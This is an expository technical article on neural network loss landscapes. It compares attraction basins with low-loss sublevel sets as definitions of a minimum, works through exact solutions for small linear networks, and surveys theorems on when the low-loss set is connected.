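# What counts as one minimum of a neural network: basins of attraction and low-loss sets

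## Two definitions of a minimum and why they give different sizes

A neural network turns an input into an output using adjustable numbers called weights. Training is the search for weights that make the outputs match a set of examples. If we write all the weights as a single list θ, each possible setting of the weights is a point in a space with one dimension per weight. A toy network has thousands of weights, and a language model has billions.

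Each point has a training loss, the average error of the network on its training data. For n examples, Sun, Li and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks*, write it in the form

L(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢ, f_θ(xᵢ)),

where f_θ(xᵢ) is the network's output on input xᵢ, yᵢ is the desired output, and ℓ measures the error between them, for instance as a squared difference. Researchers picture the loss as a landscape over weight space, with the loss as height. A local minimum is a point with an open region around it in which no other point lies lower. A global minimum has no lower point anywhere.

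These textbook definitions pick out points, which have no size. But one popular explanation of why trained networks do well on new data depends on the size of minima. According to this explanation, solutions that generalize occupy more volume in weight space than solutions that only fit the training examples, so training reaches them more often. To test this, we need to define which region around a minimum belongs to it.

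Papers use the word "basin" for two different regions. In a footnote to *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) distinguish a region where the loss is low throughout from the whole region that flows towards low loss. A glossary in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) describes a loss basin as the region of the landscape surrounding a minimum, which fits both. The two definitions give sizes different enough that switching between them can change which of two minima counts as larger.

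### How an optimizer moves through weight space

The gradient ∇L(θ) is the list of slopes of the loss along every weight. It points in the direction of steepest ascent, so an optimizer moves the other way. Gradient flow is the idealized version, a continuous motion that follows

dθ/dt = −∇L(θ).

By the chain rule the loss then changes at the rate −|∇L(θ)|², which is never positive. Gradient flow cannot go uphill.

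A computer runs gradient descent in discrete steps, repeatedly replacing θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where η is the step size (the learning rate). The path stays close to gradient flow when the steps are small, but may not when they are larger. For example, the one-dimensional loss ½Sx² has curvature S and slope Sx, so each step multiplies x by 1 − ηS. If S exceeds 2/η, this factor is below −1, so x switches sides of the minimum at every step and moves farther away from it.

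Training does not avoid such places. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, follow an image network trained with η = 0.01 on part of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The largest curvature reached the critical value 2/η = 200 at around step 2,900. The weights then began to swing back and forth along the steepest direction, and the loss rose for a while. The swings pushed the curvature back down, and for the rest of training it hovered near the threshold while the loss fell unevenly. Gradient flow takes a different route through weight space. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) states more generally that gradient flow does not approximate the path of gradient descent in this regime, which covers a large part of training. Both works replace gradient flow with another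 smooth curve, the central flow, which descends the loss while keeping the curvature below 2/η.

Most practical training adds randomness to gradient descent. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient at each step from a small random batch of examples, so two runs from the same starting weights can end at different weights.

### The attraction basin

Take an optimizer without randomness and an attractor A, meaning a point or set of points at which trajectories end up. The attraction basin of A is the set of all starting weights from which the optimizer ends at A:

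B(A) = {θ₀ : the trajectory from θ₀ converges to A}.

Liang and Montúfar (2025), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes*, use this definition for gradient descent with a fixed η and a single end point. Their results show how much depends on the optimizer, which is not obvious from the notation. They study the task of writing a number y as the inner product of two vectors u and v, with loss ½(u·v − y)². As long as η|y| is below 1, the starting points that lead to a global minimum fill a bounded, smooth region, apart from exceptions of zero volume, and this region shrinks as η grows. Near its edge, starting points that are arbitrarily close together can end at minimizers with very different norms. When η|y| exceeds 1, every global minimizer becomes unstable and attracts only a set of zero volume. Almost no starting point then leads to any of them, even though changing η does not alter the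 loss function or move its minimizers.

A basin of attraction also depends on the choice of attractor. *Don't Stop Me Yet* (2026), a paper on sampling loss minima, notes that a network with K weights and N training examples has locally at least K − N directions in which the weights can move without changing the loss. When K is larger than N, as it usually is, the minimizers form continuous sheets. A single point on a sheet typically attracts only a thin slice of starting points with zero volume, so a basin with nonzero volume needs a larger attractor. *The global convergence time of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex landscapes* (2025) uses a whole connected set of zero-gradient points as the attractor, and the basin contains every starting point from which gradient flow converges to that set.

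Lindner and Hellmann (2018), in *Stochastic basins of attraction and generalized committor functions*, recount the mathematician John Milnor's criterion for determining from the dynamics where an attractor ends. Milnor defines an attractor as a closed set whose basin has positive volume and which contains no smaller closed set with that property. For an isolated minimum at the bottom of a bowl, the attractor is the single point. On a sheet over which the end points of training spread smoothly, no set qualifies, because any patch with a basin of positive volume contains a smaller patch that also has one. Anyone measuring attraction basins in such a network therefore has to choose how much of the sheet counts as one solution.

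Dividing a landscape by steepest descent is an old idea in the physics of liquids. The review *Violation of the fluctuation-dissipation theorem in glassy systems* traces the picture to Goldstein, who described a supercooled liquid as wandering between basins of its potential energy, and the formal version to Stillinger and Weber. In *Hidden structure in liquids*, from the early 1980s, they had each arrangement of molecules follow the gradient flow equation, with energy in place of loss. Apart from exceptions of zero volume, every arrangement reaches exactly one local minimum. The arrangements that reach minimum α form a region R(α), which is connected but need not be convex. These regions fill the space and meet along boundaries of zero volume, so their volumes add up to the total. Casiulis and Martiniani (2024), in *When you can't count, sample! Computable entropies beyond equilibrium from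 basin volumes*, use that sum to estimate the number of minima by dividing the total volume by the average volume of a basin.

In physical systems, the minimum reached from a given starting point also depends on the optimizer. In *The Basins of Attraction of Soft Sphere Packings Are Not Fractal*, Suryadevara, Casiulis and Martiniani (2024) solved the steepest-descent equation accurately for tightly packed soft disks and ran two popular fast optimizers from the same starting points. For more than about 64 disks, the fast optimizers almost never reached the same minimum as steepest descent. Maps made with these optimizers showed the basins as scattered specks, which had led earlier researchers to believe that the basins were fractal. Maps made by solving the steepest-descent equation accurately show smooth regions.

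### The low-loss piece

The other definition does without an optimizer. Choose a threshold c and keep all weights whose training loss is at most c:

S_c = {θ : L(θ) ≤ c}.

The low-loss set contains every parameter setting whose loss is at most some threshold c. Mathematicians call it a sublevel set, as does *Model Merging* (2026), a review of methods for combining trained networks. The set may have several connected components, or low-loss pieces. Any two points in a piece can be joined by a path along which the loss never exceeds c, but any path to another piece must rise above c somewhere. Sun and colleagues define a bad valley as a low-loss piece that contains no global minimum.

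The loss landscape does not determine the threshold c, and Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) call their choice arbitrary in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*. They set it at a loss of 0.1 for most tasks and at 0.01 for modular arithmetic, where trained networks reach much lower losses. They report that their comparisons generally came out the same with other thresholds, but this may not hold for other networks.

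As c rises, the pieces can only grow, and two of them merge once c reaches the height of the lowest pass between them. The number of minima under this definition therefore also depends on c. Lecture notes by David Wales describe a counterpart in physics, the disconnectivity graph, which groups the minima of an energy surface by whether a path below a given energy E connects them. Across all values of E, the groups form a tree whose branches join as E rises.

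A low-loss piece can also have infinite volume. Fan and colleagues point out that in many networks, one can multiply the weights of one layer by a factor α, divide those of the next layer by α, and get exactly the same function, so the low-loss weights extend to infinity. Scherlis and Belrose avoid this problem by defining a region's size as its probability under the initialization distribution, from which the starting weights are drawn. Every region then has a size between 0 and 1. Attraction basins can be measured the same way, so their sizes can be compared with those of low-loss pieces.

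Under gradient flow, the loss never rises along a trajectory, so a trajectory that starts inside a low-loss piece stays inside it. If the piece is bounded and its only zero-gradient points belong to a single attractor, the whole piece lies in that attractor's basin. The basin usually extends much further, to points where the loss is far above the threshold c. But if c is high enough, one piece can stretch across many basins. With finite steps, the loss can rise, so even a piece that meets these conditions may not lie entirely in one basin.

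### One landscape, two rankings

A landscape with a single weight x, running from 0 to 10, shows what the choice of definition does to sizes. Let the loss be

L(x) = (x − 1)⁴ for x up to 2, and L(x) = ((x − 6)/4)² beyond 2.

The landscape has two minima with loss 0, at x = 1 and x = 6. Between them is a ridge at x = 2, where both formulas give a loss of 1. The left valley is narrow, with a very flat floor and walls that steepen quickly. The right valley is a wide parabola.

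Gradient flow converges to 1 from any starting point below 2, and to 6 from any starting point above 2. The basins of attraction have lengths 2 and 8, so the right one is four times as large.

We find the low-loss pieces by solving L(x) ≤ c in each valley. On the left, this gives |x − 1| ≤ c^(1/4), a piece of length 2c^(1/4). On the right, it gives |x − 6| ≤ 4√c, a piece of length 8√c. As c decreases, the right piece shrinks by a larger factor than the left, because √c falls by a larger factor than c^(1/4).

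| Region | Length around x = 1 | Length around x = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Attraction basin (gradient flow) | 2 | 8 |
| Low-loss piece, c = 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Low-loss piece, c = 1/256 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Low-loss piece, c = 0.0001 | 0.20 | 0.08 |

At c = 0.01 the right minimum is larger by both definitions, but by a factor of 1.3 for the low-loss pieces and 4 for the basins. The pieces are equally long at c = 1/256 (about 0.004). Below that the left piece is longer, and at c = 0.0001 it is 2.5 times as long as the right. At c = 1 the threshold reaches the top of the ridge and the two pieces merge into one of length 10. The low-loss definition then gives only one minimum, but gradient flow still divides the starting points into the same two basins.

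An optimizer that takes larger steps would change only the first row of the table. Under gradient flow, x = 0 belongs to the left minimum. But the slope there is −4, so gradient descent with η = 1 jumps over the ridge to x = 4 and then descends gradually to x = 6.

The two definitions give modestly different sizes in one dimension, but the difference grows with the number of weights because widths multiply across directions. Fan and colleagues observe that a minimum twice as wide along each of N weights fills 2^N times the volume. If the widths under the two definitions differ by a factor of 2.5 in each of 1,000 directions, the volumes differ by a factor of about 10^398.

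### Which size says how often training finds a solution

Suppose the starting weights come from an initialization distribution μ and the optimizer is deterministic. Then

probability of ending at A = μ(B(A)).

The probability that training ends at a minimum equals the share of the initialization distribution inside its attraction basin. This is true by definition, because the basin is the set of starting points that lead to that minimum. In the example, if starting points are spread evenly from 0 to 10, training has a 20% chance of ending at the left minimum and an 80% chance of ending at the right one. Suryadevara and colleagues state the same identity for their packings, where the starting points are uniformly distributed and the probability is therefore proportional to the basin's volume.

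The weighting of starting points matters for networks. In the example, starting points spread evenly from 0 to 4 would give each minimum a probability of one half, without any change to the basins. Networks start from random weights drawn from a fairly narrow distribution, so training will rarely end in a very large basin that barely overlaps this distribution.

Under SGD, the starting point θ₀ alone doesn't determine where a run ends. Instead of being inside or outside A's basin, each start has a probability p_A(θ₀) of leading to A, and the outcome probability is the average of p_A over the initialization distribution. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) define such an average for functions, treating two networks as the same if they label a test set identically. They describe it as a measure of the size of a function's basin of attraction.

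One also has to specify when the run stops. In their main experiments, Mingard and colleagues stop training after the first pass through the data that leaves no training example misclassified. If noise continues forever, a run can leave any valley it has entered, which is why Lindner and Hellmann replace the ordinary basin with versions tied to a time scale. *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?* (2024) analyzes what happens after a very long time. The probability of finding SGD near a given set of zero-gradient points then depends on what the paper calls the energy of that set, which it computes from the most likely noise-driven routes leading there from all the other sets. This energy measures neither an attraction basin nor a low-loss volume, and basin shares describe runs that stop long before it becomes relevant.

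The share of the initialization distribution inside a low-loss piece is the probability that a random draw lands in it without any training. Piece sizes therefore exactly predict the results of guess-and-check sampling, which draws weights repeatedly until one draw falls in the low-loss set, but they need not predict the results of training. In the example with c = 0.0001 and even starts, guess-and-check ends in the left piece 71% of the time (0.20 out of 0.28), while gradient flow ends there 20% of the time. Lowering the threshold further moves the first figure towards 100% and leaves the second unchanged.

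The claim that training finds larger low-loss pieces more often is therefore empirical, and it fails in a very simple landscape, though it may still be true of neural networks. The volume hypothesis is that training finds solutions that generalize because they fill more of the low-loss set, so it relies on a similar claim. Scherlis and Belrose endorse a version in which the probability of ending in a low-loss region is proportional to that region's share of the initialization distribution. For this to be true, the sizes of low-loss regions would have to be proportional to the sizes of the sets of starting points that lead to them, and establishing that would require measurement.

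The measurements so far are mixed. For handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, Fan and colleagues found a strong bias toward solutions with larger estimated volume. For modular arithmetic and a task of separating points on a spiral, they found that training sometimes arrived at a solution with a smaller volume than others that fitted the same data. They also note, in the hypothesis's favour, that many small regions with similar behaviour can together have more volume than one big region. A small volume around one trained network therefore does not show that networks behaving like it take up little volume in total.

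### Are there separate minima to compare?

All of this assumes there are at least two minima. In the one-dimensional landscape, every path between them crosses the ridge. A space of millions of dimensions has many more ways around, and researchers have repeatedly found curved paths of low loss between separately trained networks. Because of such paths, *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes the landscape as a collection of wide, connected valleys rather than discrete basins.

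That applies to low-loss pieces, but we can infer little from it about attraction basins, since two solutions in the same piece can still attract different starting points, as the two valleys do in the example at c = 1. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab, 2025) starts from this tension: low-loss paths often connect solutions, yet training generally stays in one convex region and rarely visits the points in between. Do trained networks have separate minima under either definition?

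## A small network solved exactly under both definitions

We can answer this question by hand for a very small network, and the answer changes when a second hidden unit joins the first. The network is linear, meaning that its hidden units multiply and add without applying any nonlinear function. It has one input, one output and m hidden units. Hidden unit i multiplies the input x by a weight aᵢ, and the output layer multiplies the result by bᵢ and sums over the units. The network therefore computes (a·b)x, where a and b are vectors of m weights. Suppose its task is to reproduce the input. If the squares of the training inputs average 1, the loss is

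L(a, b) = ½(a·b − 1)².

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, used this loss, with an arbitrary target in place of 1, to describe how a larger linear network learns each independent pattern in its data. Every minimizer has a·b = 1 and computes the same function, so all minimizers generalize equally well. They differ only in where they lie in weight space and how much of that space belongs to each.

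### One hidden unit

With m = 1 the weight space is a plane, and the minimizers form the hyperbola ab = 1. It has two branches, one with both weights positive and one with both negative.

The low-loss set consists of the points with |ab − 1| ≤ √(2c), which form a strip around each branch. When c is below ½, ab is positive on both strips, so they cannot touch. At c = ½ the condition becomes 0 ≤ ab ≤ 2, and the strips meet at the origin. The origin is a saddle, a point with zero gradient from which the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. Its loss is ½, and even the best path from one branch to the other has to reach that loss.

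Each strip has infinite area, so we measure its size by its probability. If a and b come from a standard normal distribution, each strip at c = 0.005 (where ab lies between 0.9 and 1.1) has a probability of about 1.3%.

For the attraction basins we need the equations of gradient flow. Write r = 1 − ab for the remaining error. Then

da/dt = r b and db/dt = r a.

Adding and subtracting the two equations gives

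d(a + b)/dt = r(a + b) and d(a − b)/dt = −r(a − b).

The sum a + b never changes sign, so every start with a + b > 0 ends on the positive branch and every start with a + b < 0 ends on the negative one. Starts on the line a + b = 0 converge to the saddle, but the line has zero area. For a symmetric matrix version of the problem, *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (2020) likewise proves that gradient flow from a random start reaches such a saddle with probability 0.

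Each basin therefore holds 50% of the standard normal distribution, while the low-loss piece inside it holds 1.3%. When c is below ½, each definition gives two minima of equal size. When c is ½ or more, there is one low-loss piece but there are still two basins.

### Conserved quantities and the exact end point

The sign of a + b determines which branch a run reaches. The exact point on the branch follows from a conserved quantity, a function of the weights that keeps its starting value throughout gradient flow. Here it is h = a² − b², whose rate of change is 2abr − 2abr = 0. A run therefore moves along the curve a² − b² = h until it meets the hyperbola ab = 1. Substituting b = 1/a gives a quadratic equation in a² with one positive solution:

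a² = (h + √(h² + 4))/2.

The final value of a has the same sign as the starting value of a + b. Wendin and Altafini (2025), in *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, derive this formula for a general target. For example, the start a = 3, b = −1 has h = 8 and ends at about a = 2.85, b = 0.35. Its initial loss is 8, far above any threshold that separates the two pieces, and b changes sign on the way.

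Each minimizer attracts only the starting points on one curve. For example, (1, 1) attracts the half-line a = b > 0. So even with one hidden unit, each minimizer has a basin of zero area, and the two basins of 50% belong to whole branches. Wendin and Altafini note that no single minimizer can be asymptotically stable. Weights pushed slightly along the branch are at another minimizer, and gradient flow does not bring them back.

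Saxe and colleagues trace the conserved quantity to the rescaling symmetry between layers, which here means multiplying a and dividing b by the same factor. In physics, Noether's theorem derives conservation laws from continuous symmetries in this way. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (Nguyen and Montúfar, 2026) shows that the correspondence is weaker for gradient flow. A quantity is conserved for all datasets exactly when its gradient is perpendicular to the gradient of the loss on every possible example, and some symmetries yield no such quantity. A linear network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs has four independent continuous symmetries but only three conserved quantities. The starting weights determine where gradient flow ends, but if the network's task is to multiply its input by a constant, the values of the three conserved quantities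 fix that end point only up to a rotation or reflection that acts on the inputs and outputs together.

Conserved quantities can also help find basins in larger problems. *State-Dependent Lyapunov Analysis of Rank-1 Matrix Factorization* (2026) describes how Mohammadi and colleagues divided weight space into surfaces that gradient flow never leaves and then worked out the regions of attraction on each surface.

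In practical training these laws hold only approximately. Nguyen and Montúfar trained a small character-level language model on Shakespeare for 20,000 steps of SGD. They tracked matrix versions of a² − b² in its attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text. For comparison they tracked the matching sums, which gradient flow does not conserve. In most layers the differences drifted less than the sums, but for one group of weights in two of the six layers this was true only for the first 5,000 steps.

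### Changing the optimizer moves the basins

Suppose b learns four times as fast as a, so that db/dt = 4ra while da/dt stays at rb. Now 2a + b is the combination that keeps its sign:

d(2a + b)/dt = 2r(2a + b).

The dividing line rotates by 18.4°, from b = −a to b = −2a. Starting points in the two opposite wedges between these lines change basin. Together the wedges span 36.9° of 360°, so they contain 10.2% of starting points if the initialization distribution is rotationally symmetric. For example, the starting point a = 1, b = −1.5 ends at about (−0.74, −1.34) with equal rates and at about (0.87, 1.14) with the faster rate for b. As the ratio of the rates grows, the line approaches a = 0 and the share of starting points that change basin approaches 25%, but the low-loss set stays the same.

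Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024) solve this problem in *Get rich quick* for one hidden unit with any number of inputs. Let w be the vector of input weights, a the output weight, and η_w and η_a their learning rates. The conserved quantity is η_w a² − η_a|w|². If it is zero or positive, the starting sign of a determines the branch. If it is negative, the direction of w matters too, and a run that starts with a positive a can end on the negative branch when w points far enough away from the target. There are still two basins, but the surface between them is curved.

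Finite steps have a similar effect. One step of gradient descent with step size η multiplies a + b by 1 + ηr and a − b by 1 − ηr, so it multiplies the quantity that gradient flow conserves by 1 − η²r², which is close to 1 for small steps. But when ab exceeds 1 + 1/η, the factor 1 + ηr is negative and the run jumps across the dividing line. With η = 0.1, the start (4, 4) moves to (−2, −2) in one step and then converges to (−1, −1), while gradient flow takes it to (1, 1). Liang and Montúfar prove that for the one-unit network at large step sizes, the only conserved continuous functions of the weights are constants.

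### Two or more hidden units

For larger m, the same sums and differences make the problem easy to solve. Let

u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2,

which are now vectors with m entries. Since a·b = (|u|² − |v|²)/2, the minimizers are the points with

|u|² − |v|² = 2.

For each choice of v, this fixes the length of u, which is at least √2, and leaves its direction free. With m = 1, the direction of u is just a sign, which can't change without u passing through 0. With m = 2 or more, u can rotate from any direction to any other, so the minimizers form one connected set. For example, the path a = b = (cos t, sin t) leads from a = b = (1, 0) to a = b = (−1, 0), and a·b stays equal to 1 along it. The barrier of ½ is therefore gone, the low-loss set is connected at every threshold, and the low-loss definition gives one minimum.

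The second hidden unit connects the branches because the task needs only one. In *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry*, Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues (2025) prove that if a two-layer linear network has equal numbers of inputs, hidden units and outputs, and the data matrices have full rank, its minimizers form two separate sets at any width.

Gradient flow acts on u and v as it did before:

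du/dt = ru and dv/dt = −rv, with r = 1 − a·b.

Each vector only changes length, so both keep their directions. One length grows at the same relative rate as the other shrinks, so the product |u||v| is also constant. At the end |u|² − |v|² = 2. Writing P for the starting value of |u||v| and substituting |v|² = |u|² − 2 gives |u|²(|u|² − 2) = P², and therefore

final |u|² = 1 + √(1 + P²).

This formula and the two constant directions determine the limit for every starting point except those with u = 0, which converge to the saddle.

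If training starts at a = (2, 0) and b = (0, 1), then |u|² = |v|² = 2.5 and P² = 6.25, so the final |u|² is 1 + √7.25, or about 3.693. Restoring the directions of u and v gives the end point a = (2.04, 0.20) and b = (0.39, 1.02), where a·b is 1 up to rounding. Gradient descent from the same start ends at |u|² = 3.66 with step size 0.1 and 3.69 with step size 0.01, so it approaches the formula's value as the step size shrinks.

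The attraction basin of a single minimizer contains only the starts with the right direction of u, the right direction of v and the right product of lengths. These starts form a single curve in a space of 2m dimensions, so the basin has zero volume. The whole connected set of minimizers attracts every start outside the m-dimensional subspace u = 0, so its basin has probability 1. This definition therefore also gives only one minimum with a basin of positive volume, unless we divide the set into parts.

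### Which minimizers training reaches most often

With one connected set, there is only one minimum, so we can't ask which minimum is larger. We can still ask how densely training lands on different parts of the set, and whether guess-and-check sampling lands on those parts equally often.

Draw all weights independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The directions of u and v are then uniformly random, and gradient flow keeps them, so training favours no direction. It does favour some lengths. A useful measure is S = |a|² + |b|², which at a minimizer also equals the largest curvature of the loss, often called its sharpness. The flattest minimizers have S = 2, with a = b and |a| = 1. By the formula above, a run that starts with product P ends at

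S = 2√(1 + P²).

Guess-and-check instead keeps the random draws that already have a·b close to 1. For m = 2 and a very low threshold, the median of S is 2√(1 + 1.58σ⁴) for gradient flow and 2 + 1.39σ² for guess-and-check.

| Standard deviation σ of the starting weights | Median sharpness, gradient flow | Median sharpness, guess-and-check |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.10 | 2.35 |
| 1 | 3.21 | 3.39 |
| 2 | 10.3 | 7.5 |

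Training from small weights ends at flatter minimizers than guess-and-check does, and training from large weights ends at sharper ones. The low-loss set has the same shape in all three rows and is thicker around flat minimizers, with a width proportional to 1/√S, but its thickness alone does not predict how often training ends there. Guess-and-check discards nearly all draws with large weights because their product a·b is rarely close to 1, while gradient flow brings each of those starts to a minimizer, often a sharp one.

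These densities assume gradient flow. Noisy training can drift along the set after reaching it, and with step sizes near the largest that still converge, the limit depends erratically on the starting point. In a three-layer nonlinear network trained on two classes of CIFAR-10, Liang and Montúfar found that at large step sizes η, the final sharpness took almost any value below 2/η. They leave open the general question of how the distribution of initializations determines the distribution of minimizers.

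### Cross-entropy loss has no finite minimizer

Every run so far has had a minimizer to converge to, but a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy loss on separable data has none. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is for each example the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label. Data are separable if some setting of the weights classifies every example correctly. Multiplying those weights by a growing factor pushes the probabilities of the correct labels towards 1 and the loss towards 0. But the loss is positive at all finite weights, so, as *Gradient Descent on Infinitely Wide Neural Networks* (2021) notes, it never reaches its lower limit of zero. No starting point leads to a minimizer, so a basin of attraction defined as the set of starting points that converge to one is empty. The low-loss set is still well defined for any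 positive threshold.

The limiting direction of the weights can be used as the attractor instead. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves that the weights of a linear classifier grow without bound but their direction converges to the maximum-margin direction, which separates the two classes with the greatest distance to the nearest example. This direction depends only on the data, so all starting points share one basin. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) extends the result to linear networks of any depth.

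With more than one layer, the individual weights can still approach different directions while the overall classifier approaches the same one. If the network with m hidden units has one training example, with input 1 and a positive label, its loss is log(1 + e^(−a·b)). The equations for u and v keep their form, but r becomes 1/(1 + e^(a·b)), which is always positive. The vector u therefore grows forever in its starting direction, and v shrinks to zero. With one hidden unit, there are two limiting directions, both weights positive or both negative, and the line a + b = 0 divides their basins as before. With two or more, every direction of u is a possible limit, and the set of starts that leads to each one has zero volume.

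In practice, a run stops long before it reaches its limiting direction. Soudry and colleagues found that the direction converges only logarithmically in the loss. Under the new loss, the run from the earlier starting point, a = (2, 0), b = (0, 1), is still 14° from its limiting direction when the loss reaches 0.01, and 5° from it when the loss reaches one millionth.

The other alternative is a stopping rule. For example, training could end once the loss falls to a threshold c, and a basin would contain all starting points from which the run enters a given low-loss piece. The number of attraction basins would then also depend on c. In the network with one hidden unit, the loss at the saddle is log 2, about 0.69, so there are two basins if c is below that value and one if it is above.

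## Theorems on when the low-loss set is one piece

The linear network of the previous section has two separate sets of minimizers with one hidden unit and a single connected set with two. Similar theorems exist for networks with nonlinear hidden units. The most common nonlinear unit is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which takes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs max(0, z). A network with one hidden layer of m such units and a single output computes

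f(x) = Σᵢ vᵢ max(0, wᵢ·x),

where wᵢ holds the incoming weights of unit i and vᵢ is its output weight. The number m is the width of the layer.

The theorems establish a weaker and a stronger property. The weaker property is that the landscape has no bad valleys, meaning that at every threshold each piece of the low-loss set contains a global minimum. From any weights, some path leads to a global minimum without going uphill. The low-loss set can still have several pieces. For example, Venturi, Bandeira and Bruna (2018), in *Spurious Valleys in Two-layer Neural Network Optimization Landscapes*, prove that linear networks of any depth and width have no bad valleys under squared loss, yet the low-loss set of a linear network with one hidden unit has two pieces at low thresholds. The stronger property is that the low-loss set is connected at every threshold, so there is exactly one minimum under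 the low-loss definition.

### Barriers that shrink as the network widens

*Topology and Geometry of Half-Rectified Network Optimization* (Freeman and Bruna, 2016) studies ReLU networks with one hidden layer. The loss is the expected squared error over the whole data distribution, rather than the average over a training set, plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute output weights. Each hidden unit's incoming weight vector has length at most 1.

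Take two networks A and B whose loss is at most c. The theorem gives a path between them along which the loss never exceeds the larger of c and a quantity ε. The proof builds the path in six parts:

1. Keep A's incoming weights fixed and move its output weights in a straight line to their best values. With fixed incoming weights, the loss is a convex function of the output weights, so on a straight line it never exceeds the higher of its two end values.
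2. Compress A into a network that uses only m − l of its units, after rotating each incoming weight vector by at most a small angle α.
3. The other l units now have output weight 0, so their incoming weights can change without affecting the loss. Give them the incoming weights of the best network with l units, then move all output weights in a straight line to those of that network.
4. Parts 4 to 6 lead from the best l-unit network to B, by the same moves in reverse.

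The two compressions are the only parts of the path where the loss can rise above its values at both ends of that part, and the rise is roughly proportional to α. The size of ε therefore depends on how well l units can do the task and on how much compression raises the loss of A and B.

Wide layers are easier to compress. The direction of each wᵢ is a point on a sphere in the d-dimensional input space. If we divide the sphere into small patches and there are many more units than patches, some patch contains many units that point in nearly the same direction, and one unit can replace several of them with little increase in loss. But the number of patches grows exponentially with d, so the theorem's bound on the gap shrinks only as m^(−1/d). Halving the bound takes 2^d times as many units, which is a factor of about 10^236 for 784-pixel images of handwritten digits.

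The result therefore establishes connectedness in the limit of infinite width, and its bound has no practical use for images. Freeman and Bruna thought extending it to several hidden layers was feasible, but *Model Merging* still describes it as short of a general theorem for deep networks. For convex losses with bounded slope, *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks* (2026) studies the same question of how high the loss must rise, in the worst case, on a path between two points of a low-loss set.

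### One more unit than training examples

Some results for the training loss on N examples are exact, with no ε. *On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (Nguyen, 2019) proves that the low-loss set is connected at every threshold if the first hidden layer has at least 2N units. *A Note on Connectivity of Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (Nguyen, 2021) lowers the required width to N + 1.

Both theorems assume that the training inputs are all different, that the loss is convex in the network's outputs (as squared error and cross-entropy are), and that the layers after the first hidden layer become steadily narrower. The activation function, which each hidden unit applies to the weighted sum it computes, must be strictly monotonic, take every real value, and not equal any weighted sum of shifted copies of itself. ReLU fails these conditions because it outputs 0 for all negative inputs. Leaky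 ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small positive number, satisfies them.

The proof for N + 1 units starts with two networks, θ and θ′, each with loss at most c. The outputs of each unit in the first hidden layer on the N training examples form a column of N numbers.

**The columns can be made to span all N dimensions.** If they don't, some unit's column is a linear combination of the others. Adjusting the other units' output weights can then exactly replace this unit's contribution as its own output weights go to 0. After that, its incoming weights and bias (a constant added to the weighted sum) don't affect the loss, so they can change until its column is linearly independent of the others. Repeating this in both networks gives each one N independent columns without changing the loss.

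**We make the two first layers equal** one unit at a time. Among N + 1 columns in N dimensions, at least one is a linear combination of the others, so θ always has a unit that can become idle. To change unit k, we copy its incoming weights to the idle unit, then transfer its output weights to this copy. Unit k is now idle and can take its incoming weights from θ′. The finished columns are linearly independent until N of them are in place, so we can always choose the idle unit from those not yet in place. The loss stays constant throughout.

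If only the output layer remains to be connected, the loss is convex in its weights, so a straight line completes the path. In a deeper network, the shared columns are linearly independent inputs to the later layers, a case the 2019 paper had already solved. Its proof moves the later layers of θ to those of θ′ while adjusting the earliest remaining layer to keep the outputs on the training examples fixed. The outputs of both networks then move in straight lines towards the same lower-loss outputs. Because the loss is convex in the outputs, neither network's loss exceeds c on the way. The adjustment requires an invertible activation function and narrowing layers.

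CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so the theorem requires a first layer of 50,001 units. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, so this layer alone has about 154 million weights. For plain ReLU, the 2019 paper requires 2N units in every hidden layer, which is 100,000 for CIFAR-10. Two consecutive layers of that width have 10 billion weights between them.

Ruling out bad valleys takes slightly less width. In the 2019 paper, one hidden layer with N units is enough if each later layer is narrower than the one before it and the activation satisfies the same conditions. Venturi and colleagues prove that N units are also enough for networks with one hidden layer and any continuous activation function.

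### When N units are not enough

With N units, a network can have no bad valleys and still have separate minimizers. Suppose there are two training examples with targets (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the network has two leaky ReLU units and two outputs. Let F be the 2 × 2 matrix whose columns are the units' outputs on the two examples, and let V be the matrix of output weights. The network fits the data exactly when

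F V = I,

where I is the identity matrix, so F has a nonzero determinant at every global minimum.

Swapping the two units, along with their incoming and output weights, leaves the network's function unchanged but swaps the columns of F, which reverses the sign of its determinant. Any path between the two versions must therefore pass through a point where the determinant is 0, and FV cannot equal I at that point. So the global minima form at least two separate sets.

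In this example, the barrier along the best path is ½. When F has determinant 0, so does FV, so the squared error summed over both examples is at least 1 and the average loss is at least ½. The loss never exceeds ½ along a path that switches off one unit, uses it as the spare unit for the swap, and then switches it on again. With a third unit there is always a spare, and by Nguyen's theorem there is no barrier.

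The same construction limits the barrier for swapping two units in any network with one hidden layer and a convex loss. Along the path, the loss need not exceed the higher of its starting value and the loss after removing one unit and readjusting the other output weights. In a network with a thousand units, the loss after removal may be tiny. Freeman and Bruna's compression extends the idea from one unit to many.

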